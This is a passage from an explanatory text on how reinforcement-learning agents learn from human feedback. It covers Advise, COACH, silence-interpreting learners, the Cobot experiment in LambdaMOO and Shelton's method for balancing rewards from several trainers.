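Say Ana has a consistency of 0.8 and has given jazz three pluses and one minus, so d = 2. Then the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With a consistency of 0.5, her presses would be coin flips, and the probability would stay at 0.5 however often she pressed. With a consistency below 0.5, the formula would treat her pluses as minuses and her minuses as pluses, which is right for someone who has mixed up the buttons.

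Advise can be added to an ordinary learning program. The agent multiplies that program's probability for each action by the probability from the feedback, then rescales the results. If the player's own estimates give jazz 40 percent and techno 60 percent, and Ana has said nothing about techno, the products are 0.4 × 0.94 for jazz and 0.6 × 0.5 for techno. After rescaling, jazz has about 56 percent. The agent has no reason to walk in circles for praise, because this calculation doesn't add praise to its reward.

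Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learning program then played 1,000 games using this feedback. For comparison, the researchers used an artificial trainer that knew one way to win every time. They set C at 0.7 for everybody.

| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
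|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Artificial trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers did better than the artificial trainer because it marked every departure from its own route as bad, even when the departure was another way to win. This result is promising for human trainers, but the volunteers watched recordings, so they had no learner to encourage or adapt to. Encouraging and adapting to the learner were the habits that caused trouble in the kitchen.

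The formula also treats a person's mistakes as independent, a weakness that Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. If Ana wrongly believes that Ben owns a certain jazz record and hates it, ten minuses from her all come from one mistake, but Advise treats them as near-certain proof.

It also adapts slowly when a trainer's opinion changes. If Ana gives a record twelve pluses and then tires of it, she has to give it twelve minuses to bring the probability back to 0.5. TAMER would adjust after a few presses, because each new press moves its prediction towards the trainer's current opinion. This property made the robot drive off, but it is useful when the trainer really has changed her mind.

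### COACH: better than usual, or worse?

Neither method can interpret Ana's two presses on soft rock. TAMER averages them to zero, and Advise treats them as evidence that cancels out. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that such presses are normal and carry information if one knows what the agent was doing at the time.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which people recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. For two rounds, each dog behaved this way while participants responded to every step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

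The first step of that round was identical for everyone. People who had been watching a bad dog gave that step an average reward of +9.8, while those whose dog had been good gave it an average of −10.8 and those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a person's feedback is close to a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the expected return if it carries on as usual from the start. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive when the action is better than what the agent normally does. Suppose jazz is worth 1 to Ana, soft rock 0.4 and techno −0.2. While the player nearly always picks techno, soft rock has an advantage of about 0.4 − (−0.2) = +0.6. Once it nearly always picks jazz, soft rock has an advantage of about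 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so Ana's positive press in the first case is consistent with her negative press in the second.

The formula also explains why feedback declines as the learner improves. When the player picks jazz every time, the advantage of jazz is 1 − 1 = 0, and Ana has no reason to press anything. Cobot's satisfied users stopped giving feedback in the same way, and its average reward fell.

The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no model of the reward and uses each piece of feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

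change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy π, α is a step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Positive feedback f makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the update larger for actions the agent rarely takes, since it has fewer chances to learn about them. If f is zero, θ doesn't change, so the agent keeps what it has learned when the trainer gives no feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

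They then used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. The trainer taught one of them by luring, a technique from animal training. This meant teaching the robot to follow a ball, using the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and giving it one large reward for the whole trip. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several steps. When the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, it drifted off course because learning about the cylinder had made it forget some of what it knew about the ball. Luring failed, as MacGlashan and colleagues had expected, because TAMER can't apply one reward to a long series of past actions. This is more a demonstration than a test, though, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew what kind of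 feedback COACH needed.

The advantage doesn't fully fit the virtual dog data either. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They were apparently annoyed that it still hadn't found the short route. The experiment shows that the agent's past behaviour affects whether people reward or punish it, but the −18.3 suggests that they also compare the agent with the behaviour they are trying to teach.

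### What silence means

COACH, TAMER and Advise, as described so far, learn nothing from silence. They therefore ignore a lot of data, since Cederborg and colleagues found that their volunteers were silent about 30 percent of the time. Some trainers' silence is informative. For example, a dog trainer who works only with treats withholds the treat when the dog gets it wrong.

Loftin and colleagues turned this into a formula. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seemed right, and with probability μ₋ after one that seemed wrong. This gives:

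P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly praises might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer stays silent after a right action with probability 0.14 and after a wrong one with probability 0.86. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence leaves only a 14 percent chance that it was right. For a trainer who mostly corrects, with the two μ values swapped, silence leaves an 86 percent chance that it was right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

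Loftin and colleagues counted how many people had each of these habits when teaching a virtual dog to chase off rats coming from 12 directions. They called trainers reward-focused if they usually responded to right actions but not to wrong ones, punishment-focused if they did the reverse, and balanced if they usually responded to both.

| Participants | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
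|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, some from dog-training groups | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Paid online workers | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |

Reward-focused training made up 55 percent of the volunteers' sessions and 11 percent of the paid workers', though some of the paid workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to train this way. Silence therefore has no general meaning, and a designer who learns what it means from one group may misread another.

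The researchers based two learning programs on the model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs the trainer's μ values in advance, while I-SABL infers them. Suppose the player has already learned from Ana's presses that jazz is right and techno is wrong on weekday evenings. If she usually pressed plus for jazz and pressed nothing for techno, she is probably reward-focused, and the player can use that to interpret her silence about a genre it has only just tried.

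In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the task perfectly in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two programs that treated feedback as numbers to average. SABL was set to assume a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence, so the gain came from treating feedback as evidence, as Advise does. In the second study, I-SABL, which also interprets silence, needed significantly fewer steps than SABL to learn the task perfectly. It was no faster at getting half or three quarters of the task right, presumably because it first had to learn the trainer's habits. About three quarters of the sessions in that study began with a reward-focused trainer, which favours a program that interprets silence.

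Cederborg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their Pac-Man experiment, the program did better when it treated silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told it would treat silence as criticism. But some of the benefit came from the videos, not from anything the volunteers meant. The moves in the videos were better than random ones, so a program that treated every move as approved also did better than one that treated every move as criticized. Telling volunteers what their silence would mean didn't help much. When they were told it would count as approval, the average score on the third board fell from 413 to 371.

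A trainer can also change how they give feedback partway through training without changing what they want. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, trainers kept the same strategy in both halves of about 85 percent of sessions. The most common change, in 6.9 percent of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced, perhaps because trainers began to punish occasional mistakes once the dog was mostly getting the task right.

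Trainers also make ordinary mistakes. When the volunteers did respond, about 8.5 percent of their feedback was wrong, and in one of the studies with paid workers it was 3.4 percent. One person kept mixing up the buttons at first, and another had trouble with the timing. These rates correspond to a consistency of about 0.92 and 0.97, much higher than the 0.7 that Cederborg and colleagues assumed. However, it's easier to see whether a dog ran towards a rat than whether Pac-Man made a good move.

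### When two people agree and seem not to

Suppose Ben's tastes have changed, and he now likes jazz and dislikes techno, exactly as Ana does. Ana only praises and Ben only corrects. Over an evening of ten jazz tracks and ten techno tracks, Ana presses plus once for each jazz track, and Ben presses minus once for each techno track. Their totals are +10 and −10, so Ana looks delighted and Ben looks miserable.

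Interpreting everyone's silence the same way can create a false conflict. If silence counts as approval, Ana seems to approve of the techno that Ben is punishing. If it counts as disapproval, Ben seems to dislike the jazz that Ana is praising. Ignoring silence avoids the false conflict, but then the player knows only what Ana thinks of jazz and what Ben thinks of techno, and can't tell that they agree. If the player estimates each person's habits separately, it can treat Ana's silence about techno as mild disapproval and Ben's silence about jazz as mild approval, and the disagreement disappears.

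Two people with the same taste can even press opposite buttons for the same track. Ana and Ben both rank jazz first, soft rock second and techno last. Ana last heard the player when it kept playing techno, so soft rock seems like progress to her and she presses plus. Ben has been listening to jazz all week, so he presses minus. A preference comparison would remove this conflict, because both would choose jazz over soft rock without having to judge soft rock against what they were used to.

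If the trainers used plus and minus buttons, the player would need to account for what each trainer had heard recently and how each one uses the buttons. It can learn this only if it can identify which remote control each press came from and who was in the room when nobody pressed anything.

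## How Cobot kept a separate record for each trainer

Unlike the music player, Cobot recorded who had rewarded it and who had been present without reacting. It could do this because LambdaMOO attached a user's name to every command and Cobot could detect who was in the room. Cobot's designers used the names to learn a separate policy for each trainer. Over five months in 2000, 254 people trained Cobot this way.

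### The Living Room

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory. It is a text-only online world laid out as a mansion, and each room is also a chat channel. Users talk and also act by typing verbs. For example, when a user types "comfort buster", everyone in the room sees a line saying that the user comforts Buster. Users wrote most of the verbs and built the rooms and the objects in them. One object, the Cockatoo, was a virtual bird that repeated things it had overheard, and most of the attention it got came from people using a command to gag it.

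*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. Guests appeared in the Linen Closet next door, so newcomers mixed with regulars who had known each other for years. Somebody spoke or acted about every eleven seconds.

Charles Isbell, one of the researchers, had already spent several months in LambdaMOO as HFh, making friends and raising the idea of such a program. Cobot arrived in September 1999 and at first did little except answer a question or two about why it was there. Users directed only about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot. After a month the researchers turned on its main service, counting who did what to whom and answering questions such as "who acts like me". The figure then rose above 50 in every 1,000, more than twice the rate for the next most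 popular character.

People also hugged, kicked and spanked Cobot, depending on how they felt about its answers. So when the researchers came to train it, users already knew Cobot and were used to praising or scolding it.

### Nine actions and how users rewarded them

On 10 May 2000, Cobot began to act without being asked. At set intervals, it picked one of nine actions.

| Kind of action | Number of actions | What Cobot did |
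|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Said nothing until the next choice |
| Topic starters | 4 | Proposed talking about sports or politics, or quoted a sentence from either section of the *Boston Globe* |
| Roll calls | 2 | Started a word game with a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation |
| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the mood of the room, for example "It sure is quiet" |
| Introductions | 1 | Introduced two users whom it had never seen interact |

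A roll call was a local custom. If one user complained of being tired of Monica Lewinsky, another might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would join in.

The researchers and a few friendly users tested Cobot in a private room before the launch, partly to find out how often it could speak without annoying people. In public it took 63,123 actions in 153 days, or about one every three and a half minutes, counting each choice to stay silent as an action.

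Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" to send Cobot a positive or negative number. Some ordinary verbs also counted, with "hug" as a mild reward and "spank" as a mild punishment. If a user reacted to the same action more than once, Cobot added the numbers. It credited all feedback that arrived before its next action to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions.

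This rule is much cruder than TAMER's way of spreading a reward over recent actions, but it suits a program that acts infrequently. If the next action is three minutes away, a trainer can take ten seconds to type "reward" and still reward the right action.

The program could credit a reward to the wrong action, because Cobot kept answering questions, returning hugs and chatting during those three minutes and didn't indicate which of its remarks came from the learning program. Suppose Cobot starts a roll call at nine o'clock. Two minutes later a user asks it who acts like her, enjoys the answer and hugs Cobot. The program records a small reward for the roll call, which she may not have seen. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in a longer account also called *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, treat such mistakes as noise in the training.

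That description is fair if the stray hugs fall about equally on all nine actions, because they then give no evidence of which action the user prefers. With enough feedback, they would mostly make a real preference less distinct. But if a user gave only a dozen rewards, four stray ones could easily have landed on the same action by chance, and the program would have treated them as a preference for that action. Giving hugs less weight than explicit rewards limited both effects.

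Some users may have hugged Cobot to improve their ranking. Cobot ranked its "playmates", the people who interacted with it most, and users competed to move up the list. One of them, Sparklebug, announced on passing Isbell's character, "I've worked SO hard to beat HFh!" The researchers had added rankings to some of Cobot's answers after seeing how much people enjoyed comparing themselves. The statistics stayed on during the training experiment, so a hug both counted towards the sender's rank and rewarded Cobot's latest action. Nobody measured how many people hugged Cobot for this reason, but the reward signal did not distinguish their hugs from sincere ones.

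### Why each user got a separate policy

Cobot learned a value function and a policy for each user, from that user's feedback alone, and mixed the policies of whoever was present. Its designers could instead have put all the rewards into one value function for the whole community. Isbell and colleagues give three reasons for keeping them separate.

Cobot kept a separate record for each trainer partly because users differed too much for it to please them without taking account of who they were. This problem had come up earlier, when Cobot learned how to respond to people by watching how others responded to them. The verb "zap", for example, gives its target a shock of static electricity. Some users zapped people as a friendly greeting, like a playful punch, while others did it to show extreme displeasure, so the right response depended on who did it.

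A single policy could have accounted for identity if its description of the situation had listed the people present. But it would have had to learn from experience that this list mattered more than, say, the pace of the conversation. The designers already knew this, so they had Cobot keep a separate record for each trainer.

Another reason was the shortage of data. Users gave feedback on fewer than 700 actions a month, and the designers expected them to lose interest if their rewards had no visible effect. A program that treats every combination of people as a new situation can't learn quickly enough to prevent that. Ten users can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and 250 users in about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. With a separate policy for each person, Cobot can use what it learns about Sparklebug on Monday again on Tuesday, even if the other users present are different.

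This argument is weaker for Cobot than for a program that stores a separate entry for each combination, because Cobot's policies were linear. Each feature of the situation had one weight for each of the nine actions, and a positive weight made the action more likely. In a shared linear policy, each user's presence would have added only nine weights. The larger difficulty would have been finding out whose weights to change. If Sparklebug rewards a roll call with fifteen people in the room, a program that receives only the reward has to work out over many evenings which of the fifteen likes roll calls. LambdaMOO identified the user who gave each reward, and ignoring that information would have been wasteful.

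The designers also expected a few people to give far more feedback than everybody else, and they didn't want those people to decide how Cobot behaved. The feedback did turn out to be uneven. The most active trainer, whom the papers call User M, responded to 594 of the 3,171 actions that drew any feedback, or nearly a fifth. If all the trainers had shared one value function, User M's rewards would have affected Cobot's behaviour even when User M was offline.

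### What mixing does to a strong preference

Mixing limits such a person's influence. Suppose User M's policy picks a roll call 99 percent of the time, and everybody else's policy picks the nine actions equally often, so it picks one of the two roll calls 22 percent of the time. If Cobot takes a plain average of the policies of those present, it starts a roll call 99 percent of the time when M is alone with it, about 38 percent with four other people in the room, and about 26 percent with nineteen others. Another thousand rewards from M would hardly change these numbers, because M's policy already picks a roll call almost every time.

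The plain average is only an illustration. The Cobot papers refer to Christian Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* for the actual rule, which gives each person present an equal number of votes and calculates how each person should use them.

The cap doesn't give everyone equal influence. A newcomer's weights all start at zero, so the newcomer's policy picks every action equally often until some rewards arrive. User M's arrival changes what Cobot does, while the arrival of someone who has given two rewards changes it very little except by diluting other people's preferences. Cobot treats people who have given no feedback as wanting every action equally often. That is a reasonable starting guess, but it means Cobot treats someone who would prefer silence, but has never typed "punish", as content with the eight other actions.

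The dilution also gave Cobot more chances to notice if M's taste changed. If Cobot had followed M's policy alone, it would have tried something other than a roll call about once in a hundred choices. With other people in the room, it did other things more often, and M could reward or punish those actions.

### Who trained Cobot

The amount of training varied enormously from one user to the next.

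| Actions to which a user responded | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

Most people tried the verbs a few times and then stopped. Twenty responses average just over two for each of the nine actions, which is too few to establish a preference unless it is very strong. For the vast majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often. Some of these users may have had no steady preference to learn, but their data look the same as those of users who had one and didn't express it often enough.

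A small group, whom the researchers called "parents", put in more effort, and a few of them had clear tastes. To express how strongly a policy favours some actions over others, Isbell and colleagues used its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all nine actions. The entropy is ln 9, or about 2.2, when every action has a probability of 1/9, and 0 when one action has a probability of 1. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally likely actions that would be just as hard to predict.

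| | User M | User S | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to which the user responded | 594 | 69 | – |
| Favourite kind of action | Roll calls | Social commentary | None |
| Probability of the favourite | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.11 for each action |
| Entropy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely actions | 1.03 | 6.9 | 9 |

The 0.99 for User M covers two kinds of roll call, one using a noun and the other a verb phrase. An even split between them would have given M's policy an entropy of at least 0.69. Its entropy was 0.03, so it picked the same kind almost every time. User S's policy was much less extreme. If it gave social commentary a probability of 0.38 and divided the rest equally among the other eight actions, its entropy would be about 1.95, very close to the reported 1.93. So Cobot had learned that S liked remarks about the mood of the room, but hardly anything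 about how S ranked the other actions.

The two users also rewarded Cobot differently. The absolute values of User M's rewards and punishments totaled 607.63, or about 1.02 per action that M responded to. User S's totaled 105.93, or about 1.54 per action. Since a hug counted for less than an explicit reward, S must often have repeated commands. In a shared value function, this repetition would have given each of S's reactions about 50% more weight than one of M's. Separate records avoided the need to determine whether S had stronger feelings or just typed more.

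### Did the policies match the people?

To check the learning, the researchers compared three quantities for each of the nine actions. The first was the average reward a user gave the action, minus that user's average over all actions. The second was the action's probability in the policy learned for that user, minus 1/9. The third was how often Cobot chose the action when the user was present, minus how often it chose the action overall.

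For both M and S, the actions ranked in nearly the same order on all three quantities. M's policy favoured the actions that M had rewarded most, and Cobot chose them more often when M was in the room. When M left, Cobot's choices became more even again.

This confirms that the system worked in a busy public room, from a typed command to a change in behaviour that depended on who was present. That was far from certain, given the stray hugs and limited data. But Cobot computed the policies from the same rewards that the researchers compared them with, so a working algorithm should produce a close match. The comparison can't show that M and S enjoyed the result. It also covers only two people, whom the researchers chose because both were active and had strong preferences. The other policies that departed from uniform choice did so less dramatically.

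Some users' preferences seemed to depend on the situation. For each user, Cobot tracked features such as how busy the room was, how many of the user's usual companions were present, which groups of verbs people had been using lately, and whether there had just been a roll call. One extra feature was always on, so its nine weights represented what the user liked in any situation. The researchers measured the angle between these weights and the weights of each of the other features. An angle near zero means the feature only strengthens the user's usual preference, while a large angle means it changes which actions the user prefers.

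| User | Feature that mattered | Angle | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Recent or repeated roll calls | 40° | Disliked roll calls more when there had been several |
| O | Pace of activity | 27–33° | Changed with how busy the room was |
| C | Recent roll calls by others | 34° | Had strong views during a "roll call party" |
| P | Which room Cobot was in | 22° | Wanted something different in Cobot's own home |
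| B | Presence of people who often address B | 10° | Responded differently among friends |

User P's case is easy to believe, since P used to follow Cobot to its home, where it was generally alone, and train it there. User B's case is much weaker. In 2006, Isbell and colleagues only speculated that B ignored Cobot when surrounded by friends, though Isbell, Shelton and colleagues had written earlier, in *Cobot*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, that B appeared to do this. Unrelated sets of weights would tend to be about 90 degrees apart, so even User O's 40 degrees leaves a good deal of overlap with O's usual preferences. The researchers picked out these features with cut-offs for the angle and the size of the weights, and supported the interpretations with their own observations of the users. They didn't report how many features would pass the cut-offs by chance.

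### Why the average reward fell

Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning is working, but Cobot's fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute the fall to drift and to satisfied users not giving feedback, and they argue that average reward is probably the wrong measure for a program that people train in their spare time.

A program's reward can fall even as the program improves. In an invented example, Cobot at first picks roll calls 2 times in 9, and User M rewards every one of them with +1, so M's average reward per action is 0.22. Later, Cobot picks roll calls 99 times in 100 when M is there. M still wants them but is used to them by now and rewards only one in twenty, so the average drops to about 0.05.

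Something like this seems to have happened with M and S. Both gave less feedback as time went on, although Cobot had learned policies that matched their earlier rewards. The total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive, also fell. If users had been getting angrier, more punishments should have kept the total up.

But people also stop pressing buttons when they are bored, and the researchers thought boredom was common in LambdaMOO. A decline in all feedback could mean that a user is satisfied or that they no longer care what Cobot does, and we can't tell which from the chart of average reward. It is also unclear which actions the chart covers. According to its caption, it covers only actions that drew feedback, but its horizontal axis runs to about 60,000, which fits all 63,123 actions and is far more than the 3,171 that drew any. If the average covers every action, it includes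 the hours when M was away, and M's average could have fallen simply because M visited less often.

There is good reason to reject average reward as a measure of Cobot's success, but its fall isn't evidence of success either. To find out whether users were satisfied or bored, the researchers could have counted feedback only while each user was present, or occasionally had Cobot do something the user had previously punished. A satisfied user should object, but a bored one probably wouldn't.

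### Who could overrule the training

Besides giving rewards, any user could control Cobot with a "silence" verb, which stopped it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time. It could still whisper answers to individuals during that time.

Users could quiet Cobot by training it or by typing "silence". Rewarding silence or punishing chatter changed only that user's policy, which then had to compete with the policies of everyone else in the room, whereas typing "silence" overruled the whole room at once. The limits on each trainer's influence therefore applied only while nobody used that command. It still makes sense to have one, since an irritated user can't wait for several weeks of training.

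Cobot's statistics caused another problem by giving people a new reason to do things in front of it. Some repeatedly asked it questions aloud, filling everybody's screen with the replies. In response, the researchers gave themselves and a chosen group of regulars the power to make Cobot ignore a particular player. Cobot then stopped interacting with that player, except to say occasionally that it was ignoring them. Isbell and colleagues called these measures the minimum necessary.

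A player whom Cobot ignored presumably couldn't train it either. The regulars thus had some say over who counted as a trainer, a decision that comes before how to combine the trainers' rewards. They probably used this power as intended, against people who were flooding the room, but nothing in the learning algorithm would have stopped them from using it against someone whose taste they disliked.

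Some users wanted to be rid of Cobot, complaining that it had made the room noisier or permanently changed the room's character. The researchers let people opt out of Cobot's statistics, and LambdaMOO's "gag" command let them hide its output from their screens. But users who gagged Cobot no longer saw what it did, so they had nothing to reward or punish. The 254 trainers therefore probably underrepresent the users who liked Cobot least.

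### What one unrepeatable experiment can show

LambdaMOO changed constantly and had a single population of users around the world, so Isbell and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment there. They presented the work as a case study of their choices. In later work on Cobot, the group built a system that let someone on the telephone talk with people in LambdaMOO (*CobotDS*, Kearns, Isbell and colleagues, 2002).

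Some of the findings don't need a control group. Over those five months, most trainers responded to 20 actions or fewer, a handful responded to many more, and feedback dwindled. It is less certain that other groups would behave the same way. LambdaMOO's users were curious about programmed characters, mostly comfortable with technology, and already familiar with Cobot, and little depended on what it learned. People who train a program as their job might spread their effort more evenly.

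The experiment didn't test whether separate policies work better than a shared one. Cobot never ran with a single value function for everybody, or with a policy that ignored feedback and chose at random. The designers had good reasons for keeping separate records, but those reasons aren't experimental evidence. The results show that the design could work for at least two people, but not how much worse a shared policy would have done.

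The designers could have made part of this comparison without going back to LambdaMOO, because Cobot had logged every situation, action and reward with the user's name. They could have fitted one shared model and a set of separate models to the first four months, then checked which better predicted the rewards in the fifth. The separate model would almost certainly have predicted User M's rewards better. The shared model might have done better for the 218 people who gave little feedback, because it would at least have reflected what was generally popular. This test would measure only prediction, not how people would have reacted to a Cobot that behaved differently.

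Isbell and colleagues called the results "preliminary but compelling" in their first report on the training. The later papers call the results compelling but drop the word "preliminary". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because the later papers cover the same five months and 3,171 events.

Isbell and colleagues listed conflicting rewards among the main challenges, and they reported how Cobot behaved when M was present and when S was present, but not what happened when two people with opposed preferences were in the room together. Users M and O would have made a good test. M wanted roll calls nearly all the time, while O disliked them, especially when there had already been several. If both were in the Living Room, M's policy would keep producing the repetition that O objected to, and O's policy would disfavor roll calls more strongly after each one. Cobot would probably have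 alternated between pleasing M and pleasing O, and the logs may well have contained evenings when it did.

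## Combining rewards that are not on a common scale

A music player that keeps a separate record of each person's rewards still has to pick one track when Ana and Ben are both in the room. Suppose Ana prefers jazz and Ben prefers techno, and Ana's remote sends +1 or −1 while Ben's sends +2 or −2. If the player adds the rewards, jazz scores 1 − 2 = −1 and techno scores −1 + 2 = +1. The player therefore picks Ben's choice whenever they disagree, only because his remote sends bigger numbers.

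The player can compare Ben's rewards with each other. If one policy earns an average reward of 1.5 from him and another earns 0.5, he prefers the first, and he would still prefer it if his remote sent half as much. But the player can't directly compare Ben's 1.5 with Ana's 0.8, because their rewards aren't on a common scale. Shelton, whose algorithm Cobot used to mix its users' policies, argued that people shouldn't get more control because they reward in larger numbers, or because of any other distortion that keeps their returns in the same order.

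Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which policy is best for that person alone. So the player couldn't work out Ana's scale even if it watched her choose music for years. Yet doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total. Economists and moral philosophers have long been sceptical of comparing satisfaction between people because satisfaction also has no shared unit.

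### What rescaling assumes

The simplest repair is to stretch or shrink each person's returns until they run from 0 to 1:

rescaled return = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

This removes the advantage of Ben's remote. It also assumes that the gap between the best and the worst policy matters equally to everyone. If Chloe barely notices the music and Ben has a migraine, the formula still gives their rewards the same range.

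The result also depends on which options are available. Suppose that after rescaling, Ana gives jazz 1, techno 0.2 and silence 0, while Ben gives techno 1, jazz 0.1 and silence 0. Techno wins by 1.2 to 1.1. Then someone adds polka to the player. Ana likes it no more than silence, but Ben hates it as much as he loves techno, which puts it at −1 on his old scale. Rescaling his rewards to run from 0 to 1 again leaves techno at 1 but raises jazz to 0.55. Jazz now wins by 1.55 to 1.2, although neither has changed their mind about jazz or techno.

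### Equal votes in place of equal rewards

Shelton's algorithm gives each trainer the same amount of control over the policy, whatever numbers the trainer sends. Each trainer who is present has a total effort of 1 to spread over the situations the agent can be in. In each situation, the trainer also has a vote, which is a set of probabilities for the actions that adds up to 1. The policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

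π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of action a in situation x, αₛ(x) is the effort that trainer s spends on that situation, vₛ(x, a) is the trainer's vote for the action, and both sums run over the trainers present. Suppose Ana spends 0.8 of her effort on evenings and 0.2 on mornings, while Ben does the opposite. Ana votes only for jazz and Ben only for techno. The player then picks jazz 80 percent of the time in the evening and techno 80 percent of the time in the morning. Strength of feeling still counts, but it is compared only within one trainer, such as how strongly Ana feels about the evening compared with the morning.

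The trainers don't fill in these votes. The program works them out from the rewards, and for that it needs to estimate the return each trainer would get from policies it has never tried. Shelton assumed that every trainer has one preferred policy, and that the trainer's return falls as the agent's policy moves away from it. He measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

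KL(p, π) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / π(a))

Here p is the preferred policy and π is the actual one. If they are identical, the divergence is 0. Suppose Ana wants jazz 80 percent of the time and techno 20 percent. If the player splits its choices evenly, the divergence is about 0.19. If it plays jazz 20 percent of the time and techno 80 percent, the divergence is about 0.83.

The estimate of a trainer's return is then:

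estimated return = b − a × Σ β(x) KL(p(x), π(x))

The numbers β(x) add up to 1 and represent how much each situation matters to the trainer, while a and b set the scale and the level of the trainer's rewards. The program finds these values by following various policies, recording the average reward each trainer gives each policy, and picking the values that best fit those averages.

The votes depend only on β and p, so the scale of Ben's rewards doesn't affect them. If he doubles every reward, a and b double, but β and p stay the same. Stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the votes exactly unchanged. Other distortions, such as giving +1 for tolerable music and +50 for anything better, would change the fitted preferences, so the algorithm doesn't protect against all order-preserving distortions, which Shelton wanted it to do.

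The program uses these estimates to calculate each trainer's best response, which is the votes and efforts that give that trainer the highest estimated return if everyone else's stay fixed. It alternates between using a formula to find the best votes for the current efforts and shifting a little effort to the situations where it most increases the trainer's estimated return. A few tens of rounds are usually enough.

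One trainer's best response changes what is best for the others, so the program starts with each trainer voting for their preferred policy, then repeatedly replaces all the votes at once with the best responses. If the changes start to grow, it moves only halfway to the new votes, which keeps them from swinging back and forth. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no trainer would gain by changing only their own vote. Shelton thought this would also give trainers no reason to lie about their rewards.

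### A vote is not a preference

If the system learned and stored the votes directly, which would be simpler, a trainer could benefit from voting for something other than what he wants. Shelton explained this using a case with one situation and two actions. In terms of the music player, suppose Ana wants only jazz and Ben wants an equal mix of jazz and techno. If Ben votes for the equal mix, the player picks jazz 75 percent of the time, which is too often for him. His best response is to vote only for techno, which makes the policy half jazz and half techno, as he wants.

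Then Ana goes out. If the player has stored only the votes, it plays techno all the time, because Ben's vote was chosen to offset hers. If it has stored Ben's preferred policy, it recalculates the votes without Ana and gives him the equal mix.

While Ana is at home, though, Ben gets exactly his favourite policy and she gets half of hers. This happens even though they have equal votes, because Ben's taste lies in the middle. Shelton said only that whether this policy is correct depends on how one defines the problem.

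### Two simulated worlds

Shelton tested the algorithm on two small simulated worlds in which programs gave the rewards. In the first, an agent picks up cargo at a loading place and delivers it to any of three receivers, each of which rewards only the deliveries it gets. The agent always returns to a junction, where it chooses one of four routes without knowing whether it is carrying cargo. If only one receiver's rewards counted, the best policy would therefore be to pick at random between the loading place and that receiver.

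After 300 rounds of 200 steps, the algorithm had learned these preferences. Each receiver's vote strongly favored its own delivery route to counteract the other receivers' votes. The resulting policy chose the four routes about equally often. When Shelton removed one receiver, the votes and the policy changed without any further learning.

The result adapts well, but the agent could do better for every receiver. A trip to a receiver brings a reward only if the trip before it was to the loading place. If all trips take equally long and the agent picks each route a quarter of the time, each receiver gets a delivery on 1/4 × 1/4 of the trips, or about 6 in every 100. If the agent went to load half the time and divided the other half equally among the receivers, each would get a delivery on 1/2 × 1/6 of the trips, or about 8 in 100. The receivers don't reach this policy in equilibrium because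 a trip to the loading place helps all three, so each does better by leaving the others to vote for it.

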